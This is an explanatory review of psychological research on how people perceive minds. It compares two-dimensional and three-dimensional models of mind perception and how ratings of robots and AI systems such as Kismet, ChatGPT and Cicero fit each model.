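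Malle's matching of the two models works for pain, telling right from wrong, communicating and seeing, but not for happiness, love, goals or free choice. One model groups happiness and love with guilt and pride, while the other groups them with pain and tiredness.

The different item lists may partly explain why the studies found different dimensions. Malle's pool for study 4 had 12 items meant for Affect, 10 for Reality Interaction and 20 for Moral and Mental Regulation. So many moral and social-cognitive items could form a dimension without the positive emotions. Weisman and colleagues had fewer such items, which grouped with the social emotions.

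### Emotion in five cultures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans. For *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life* (2021), Weisman and a different group of colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked simple questions about humans, animals and other beings, such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love. The study was part of the Mind and Spirit Project, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst describes as a collaboration between anthropologists and psychologists. According to Inverse, the researchers approached adults in public places, such as a bus station, and recruited most of the children through elementary schools.

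In every country studied, among both adults and children, cognitive abilities formed a group separate from bodily sensations. The place of social emotions varied: in some groups of participants they belonged with bodily sensations, in others with cognitive abilities, and in others they formed a third dimension. The division into body, heart and mind, where "heart" refers to social emotions, is therefore one of several that people use.

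In *What the mind is*, a comment on the study, Malle (2021) called the evidence for shared features compelling but objected that the list of 23 capacities left out morality and social cognition, the capacity to understand what others think and feel. When US studies included such items, they formed a strong dimension of their own, and emotions shifted towards experience. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu merged emotion with perception and cognition. Malle suggested that moral and social items might provide a contrast that separated emotion from perception and cognition, making the cultures look more alike.

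This prediction is testable, but the missing items cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in all five countries answered questions about the same capacities, and only some merged emotion with cognition, so the participants, or how they understood the questions, must also have differed. Adding moral items might reduce the difference in results or reveal new ones, since cultures may also differ in where they place morality.

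The two dimensions found in Ghana and Vanuatu also differ from the two found in 2007. In the 2007 survey, joy was grouped with hunger and pain, but adults in Ghana and Vanuatu grouped emotions with thinking and perceiving.

### Results with two dimensions

Some researchers who moved away from the 2007 format still found two dimensions. In *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, published in a journal for psychology students, Brandon McMurtrie analyzed ratings from 181 people using principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis. McMurtrie used several rules to decide how many factors to keep, rather than relying on eigenvalues above 1. The ratings supported two dimensions, so the 2007 result does not depend on the statistical choices critics had objected to. The study is weaker evidence against Malle, whose argument concerns the choice of items.

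Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, moved further from the original list. They were concerned that people may sense a mind in a machine while denying that it can feel hunger. They therefore ran a large web survey using a semantic differential, in which people place a character between pairs of opposite words. They found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, which they matched with experience and agency.

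A longer list of capacities does not guarantee a third dimension. When Weisman and colleagues used their 40 capacities in the 2007 task, they found only two dimensions. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people rated a single robot on the 2007 capacities, and their ratings yielded three dimensions. The second experiment used slightly different descriptions of the robot and yielded only two. The number of dimensions depends on both the list and the task, and Malle changed both at once.

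Kozak, Marsh and Wegner found three dimensions, as did Weisman and colleagues and Malle. In each case, one dimension centred on feeling and another included memory. The third was intention for Kozak, Marsh and Wegner, social emotion for Weisman and colleagues, and morality with self-regulation for Malle. Because they differ on what the 2007 model left out, their agreement on the number of dimensions should not be taken as support for a single structure. Together, their results still make it likely that two dimensions are too few to describe a single mind in detail.

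The contrast between bodily feeling and cognition has much broader support. It appeared in all five countries, among both children and adults, and in both three-part models. It also resembles the smaller component of the 2007 ratings before rotation.

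## Where robots and AI systems land under each model

The only machine in the 2007 survey was the robot Kismet. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kismet was rated about the same as the dead woman on experience, and between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency.

Kismet's description probably raised its agency score. Gray and colleagues told respondents that this "sociable" robot "perceives" social signals through sound and sight and sends back signals of "his own". That description is relevant to two of the seven agency capacities, conveying thoughts or feelings to others and understanding how others feel.

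The scoring method also raised Kismet's Agency score because respondents thought it felt less than other characters do. A character's Agency score combines its ratings on both agency and experience capacities. Because the method makes Agency and Experience scores uncorrelated, some experience capacities have negative weights in the Agency formula. The published loadings imply weights of about +.31 for self-control and +.24 for memory, but −.24 for hunger, −.17 for fear and −.12 for pain. A character rated one standard deviation below average on hunger, fear and pain therefore gains about half a standard deviation of Agency from those three ratings alone.

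### The same ratings under two models

In the 2017 studies, people strongly agreed that robots can see things and sense temperatures but largely denied that robots have free will or can tell right from wrong. Weisman and colleagues point out that this pattern fits the 2007 model badly, because people grant robots some kinds of experience and deny them some kinds of agency.

The table shows how much the choice of model matters. Its ratings are invented, but they match the pattern in the 2017 study and use its scale from 0 to 6.

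| Capacity | Invented rating for a robot | 2007 model | Body-heart-mind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | 0 | Experience | Body |
| Experiencing pain | 0 | Experience | Body |
| Having free will | 0 | Not on the list | Body |
| Experiencing pride | 0 | Experience | Heart |
| Telling right from wrong | 1 | Agency | Heart |
| Exercising self-restraint | 1 | Agency | Heart |
| Working toward a goal | 4 | Agency | Mind |
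| Remembering things | 5 | Agency | Mind |
| Communicating with others | 5 | Agency | Mind |
| Seeing things | 5 | Not on the list | Mind |
| Sensing temperatures | 5 | Not on the list | Mind |

Simple averages under the 2007 model give the robot 0 for experience and 3.2 for agency, a profile much like Kismet's. Under the body-heart-mind model, the same robot scores 0 for body, 0.7 for heart and 4.8 for mind. Its moderate agency score is an average of high ratings for memory, communication and goals and low ratings for morality and self-restraint.

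The argument about experience is weaker than the one about agency. It assumes that seeing counts as experience, which the 2007 survey never tested. When Weisman and colleagues put their 40 capacities into the 2007 task, sensing temperatures grouped with experience, but seeing grouped with agency. People also deny robots free will and the ability to tell right from wrong. Both of these grouped with agency, so denying them to robots is a clearer problem for the 2007 model.

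### Emotions in a machine without a body

In *Emotions as the product of body and mind* (2021), Weisman, Dweck and Markman examined how the dimensions of body, heart and mind depend on one another. They reanalysed ratings from 1,758 adults, 1,442 of whom came from the four main studies of 2017. For each rating of a character, they calculated a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, using six capacities per dimension.

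In the first study, the robot's average mind score was 0.59 higher than both its body score and its heart score. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the robot must have averaged at least 0.59 for mind and at most 0.41 for body and heart. The beetle's body and mind scores were nearly equal, and both were more than 0.4 above its heart score.

Across all the characters and studies, people rarely rated heart above the other two dimensions. Heart exceeded body in 4 to 11 percent of ratings, and it exceeded mind in 1 to 4 percent. Weisman and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the heart score from the other two:

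heart = 0.01 + 0.20 × body − 0.04 × mind + 0.34 × body × mind

The last term is an interaction, so body and mind together add more to the heart score than the sum of their separate effects. A character that scores 1 for mind and 0 for body has a predicted heart score of −0.03, effectively zero. The predicted score is 0.21 with 1 for body and 0 for mind, and 0.51 with 1 for both.

If people see a machine as having no bodily sensations, the equation predicts that improving its memory, perception or reasoning will not make them think it can feel love or guilt. "Body" here means capacities such as hunger, pain and fatigue, so giving a chatbot a metal shell would not necessarily change the prediction.

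The data are correlational, and the scales overlap in meaning. The body scale included fear in every study and pleasure in the four 2017 studies. Someone who denies that a robot can feel fear or pleasure will probably also deny that it can feel love, whatever they think about bodies. The robot ratings also provide little evidence that body comes before heart, because they were about equally low on both.

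Children answered differently. Among 445 children aged 4 to 9, Weisman and colleagues found no interaction between body and mind scores. A higher mind score predicted a higher heart score even when the body score was zero (b = 0.21), so children may be readier than adults to attribute emotions to a clever machine. In *Extraordinary entities*, a review of earlier studies, Weisman (2022) likewise concludes that adults explain robots mainly by perception, memory and goals, while children also apply ideas about emotions and relationships.

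### Malle's dimensions and the single line

Malle's 2019 paper reports how capacities group together but does not report how highly people rated robots. Malle's slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, present the robot ratings in two charts. One shows the capacities people think a home robot and a military robot have, on a scale from 0 to 7, and the other shows the capacities people want those robots to have, on a scale from −3 to 3.

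Judging by the content of Malle's dimensions, a robot should score high on Reality Interaction, which covers seeing, communicating and learning, and low on Affect. Moral and Mental Regulation combines planning, which people tend to attribute to robots, with telling right from wrong, which they tend not to. With the invented ratings of 4 and 1, the two capacities average 2.5, another middling score that hides the difference between them. Malle's five-part version avoids this by scoring moral cognition separately from planning and social understanding.

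The one-dimension model reduces all of this to a single position. Two of the Sydney studies used six capacities. A robot with the invented ratings, and a 0 for desire, would average 1.2 out of 6 on them, despite its 5 for memory. An animal with a little of all six could get the same average, so a single score is especially uninformative about machines with a few strong capacities.

### Ratings of 14 AI systems

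Ladak and colleagues used the 2007 dimensions to compare real AI systems. They asked 975 US adults to rate 13 characters each, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, such as a rock, a river, a corporation, an ant and a toddler. Participants saw a picture and two sentences about each character, and rated its agency (planning and working toward goals, and self-control) and its experience (pain and pleasure) from 0, "not at all", to 100, "a great deal". They also rated each character's moral agency, such as how responsible it would be for a bad outcome, and its moral patiency, such as how wrong it would be to harm it.

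| Measure | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy (39.4) | Rock (4.0) | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | Plate (3.6) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | Plate (9.3) | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) | Rock (11.7) | 95.4 |

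ChatGPT's experience score did not differ significantly from that of a rock or a hard drive. On agency, ChatGPT and two other chatbots, Replika and Wysa, scored around the middle of the AI systems.

The paper's abstract correctly places AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, but this may suggest that ants were the lowest-rated animals. The chicken was rated lowest, and five AI systems did not differ significantly from it: AgentGPT, the humanoid robot Sophia, the Tesla car, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Cicero. Cicero also did not differ significantly from a toddler. Ants may have scored well because they work together to build nests, while toddlers' limited self-control may have lowered their score. With only two questions per dimension, such details can change the order considerably.

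### Why Kismet seemed to have more agency

Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old on agency, while every system in the 2025 study scored well below a chimpanzee. The studies measured agency differently, so these results do not show that people now see less of it in machines.

The 2007 ratings were relative, so a robot could score in the middle for planning even if respondents thought it could barely plan, as long as half of the other characters seemed worse at it. Kismet was compared with characters that included a fetus, a frog and a dead woman. Participants in the 2025 study rated each character on its own, so low-scoring characters could not raise a robot's score in the same way.

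The 2007 Agency score also included memory, communication and thought, which people attribute to machines more readily than self-control. Ladak and colleagues averaged their two agency questions, so a low rating for pain could not increase a machine's agency score.

### More recent ratings of chatbots

The 2025 study was published in April of that year, and its participants rated systems available before then, including AlphaZero (2017) and Cicero (2022). The ratings therefore can't show how people see the more autonomous AI agents of late 2026.

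Banks and Li provide newer figures from visitors to fairs, shopping areas, campuses and a museum. On a 1-to-7 scale, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After chatting for 15 minutes with a companion on the Replika app, they gave it 3.92 and 2.29. On a 0-to-100 scale, the companion's scores would be about 49 and 21. These look higher than the 2025 figures, but the difference is not evidence of a trend, because Banks and Li used more of the 2007 capacities and asked people how strongly they agreed with statements.

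The way an AI is described also affects how people rate its mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which an AI was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient raised perceptions of its mind more than calling it autonomous did. Calling it sentient also raised its perceived autonomy more than calling it autonomous raised its perceived sentience. Information about one dimension can therefore change ratings on the other, which makes Kismet's score harder to interpret without its description.

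These studies mostly keep the 2007 dimensions or use broader measures of mind. They do not show whether chatbots have the high-mind, low-heart profile that the body-heart-mind model predicts. The two experience questions in the 2025 study cannot test this because they covered "physical or emotional" pain and pleasure together.

### Responsibility and moral concern

The 2007 account linked agency to responsibility and experience to moral concern. For AI systems, Ladak and colleagues found that each additional point of agency predicted 0.28 more points of moral agency, but each additional point of experience predicted nearly as many, 0.26. Moral patiency fitted the 2007 account better, with each additional point of experience predicting 0.43 more points, compared with 0.20 for agency.

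Some AI systems fit the two-dimensional model poorly. Of the 14 systems, Cicero was rated highest in agency, but only Roomba and AlphaZero were rated lower in moral agency. The Tesla car was rated highest in moral agency, level with a chimpanzee, perhaps because a car can kill someone. Agency and experience together explained only 11 percent of the variation in the systems' moral agency ratings.

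Malle's slides report that, in a dilemma about a robot in a mine, 33.5 percent of participants denied that the robot was a moral agent, giving reasons such as its lack of a moral compass or free will. The rest treated it as a proper target of blame, even though people in the 2017 ratings tended to deny that robots can tell right from wrong.

### Unease at humanlike robots

People often feel uneasy about robots that look or act almost human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. In 2012, Kurt Gray and Wegner proposed that perceived experience causes this unease. According to Weisman and colleagues' summary of the finding, robots seem uncanny when people perceive more experience in them, but not when they perceive more agency.

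Weisman and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, that people may be comfortable with machines that perceive and reason but unsettled by machines with emotions or bodily sensations. This refines the 2012 claim more than it contradicts it, because the 2007 experience capacities already included emotions and bodily sensations and left out perception. A single experience score cannot show whether a robot that feels hunger is as unsettling as one that feels love. The body-heart-mind model separates these capacities, but the 2017 studies did not measure unease, so the question remains open.

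Comparing more and less humanlike robots would not show what causes the unease. In a study reported in Malle's slides, 510 people each rated one of 24 robots. The more human a robot looked, the higher it scored on Affect (r = .60), social and moral cognition (.52) and Reality Interaction (.49). With only 24 robots, these correlations are too close to rank. A humanlike appearance seems to raise all three dimensions at once, so any of them could be responsible.

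Experiments that vary how an AI is described can separate the causes better, though not completely. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. This suggests that experience is not the only perceived capacity that makes people uncomfortable with machines. It does not refute the 2012 claim, because feeling threatened by AI is different from finding a robot creepy.

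### Whether people mean it literally

A person can say that a chess program "wants" to trap the queen without believing that it wants anything. Rating scales do not distinguish this way of speaking from literal belief. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults about the difference directly. Participants indicated whether they believed that robots have thoughts and intentions, believed that robots lack genuine ones, or did not know.

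| Answer | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They lack, or cannot have, thoughts and intentions | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |

Most participants denied that current robots literally have thoughts and intentions, but many left open the possibility that future robots will. A yes-or-no question would have hidden the large group who were unsure.

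Thellman and colleagues also distinguish belief from acceptance. Belief is involuntary, while acceptance means choosing to treat a statement as true for some purpose, such as predicting what a robot will do next. They expected acceptances to change more easily than beliefs, so they had participants consider 15 statements about thinking before answering the question about robots in principle a second time. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the answers reflected beliefs, but the exercise was short and general, and people may repeat an answer to be consistent.

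The study covered thoughts and intentions, not feelings, and its small convenience sample cannot represent the public. Still, it gives reason for caution about moderate agency scores. Participants in the 2025 study rated a corporation higher in agency than any AI system, and few people would conclude that a corporation literally has a mind of its own. "Making plans" can describe what a company or a program does, while "feeling pain" is harder to read that way. This difference between the questions may explain some of the gap between agency and experience in ratings of AI.

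Average scores are also ambiguous. If a machine averages 8 out of 100 for experience, everyone may have given it 8, or one person in ten may have given it 80 and the rest 0. The second possibility is realistic. Ladak and colleagues cite a US survey in which 10 percent of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient.
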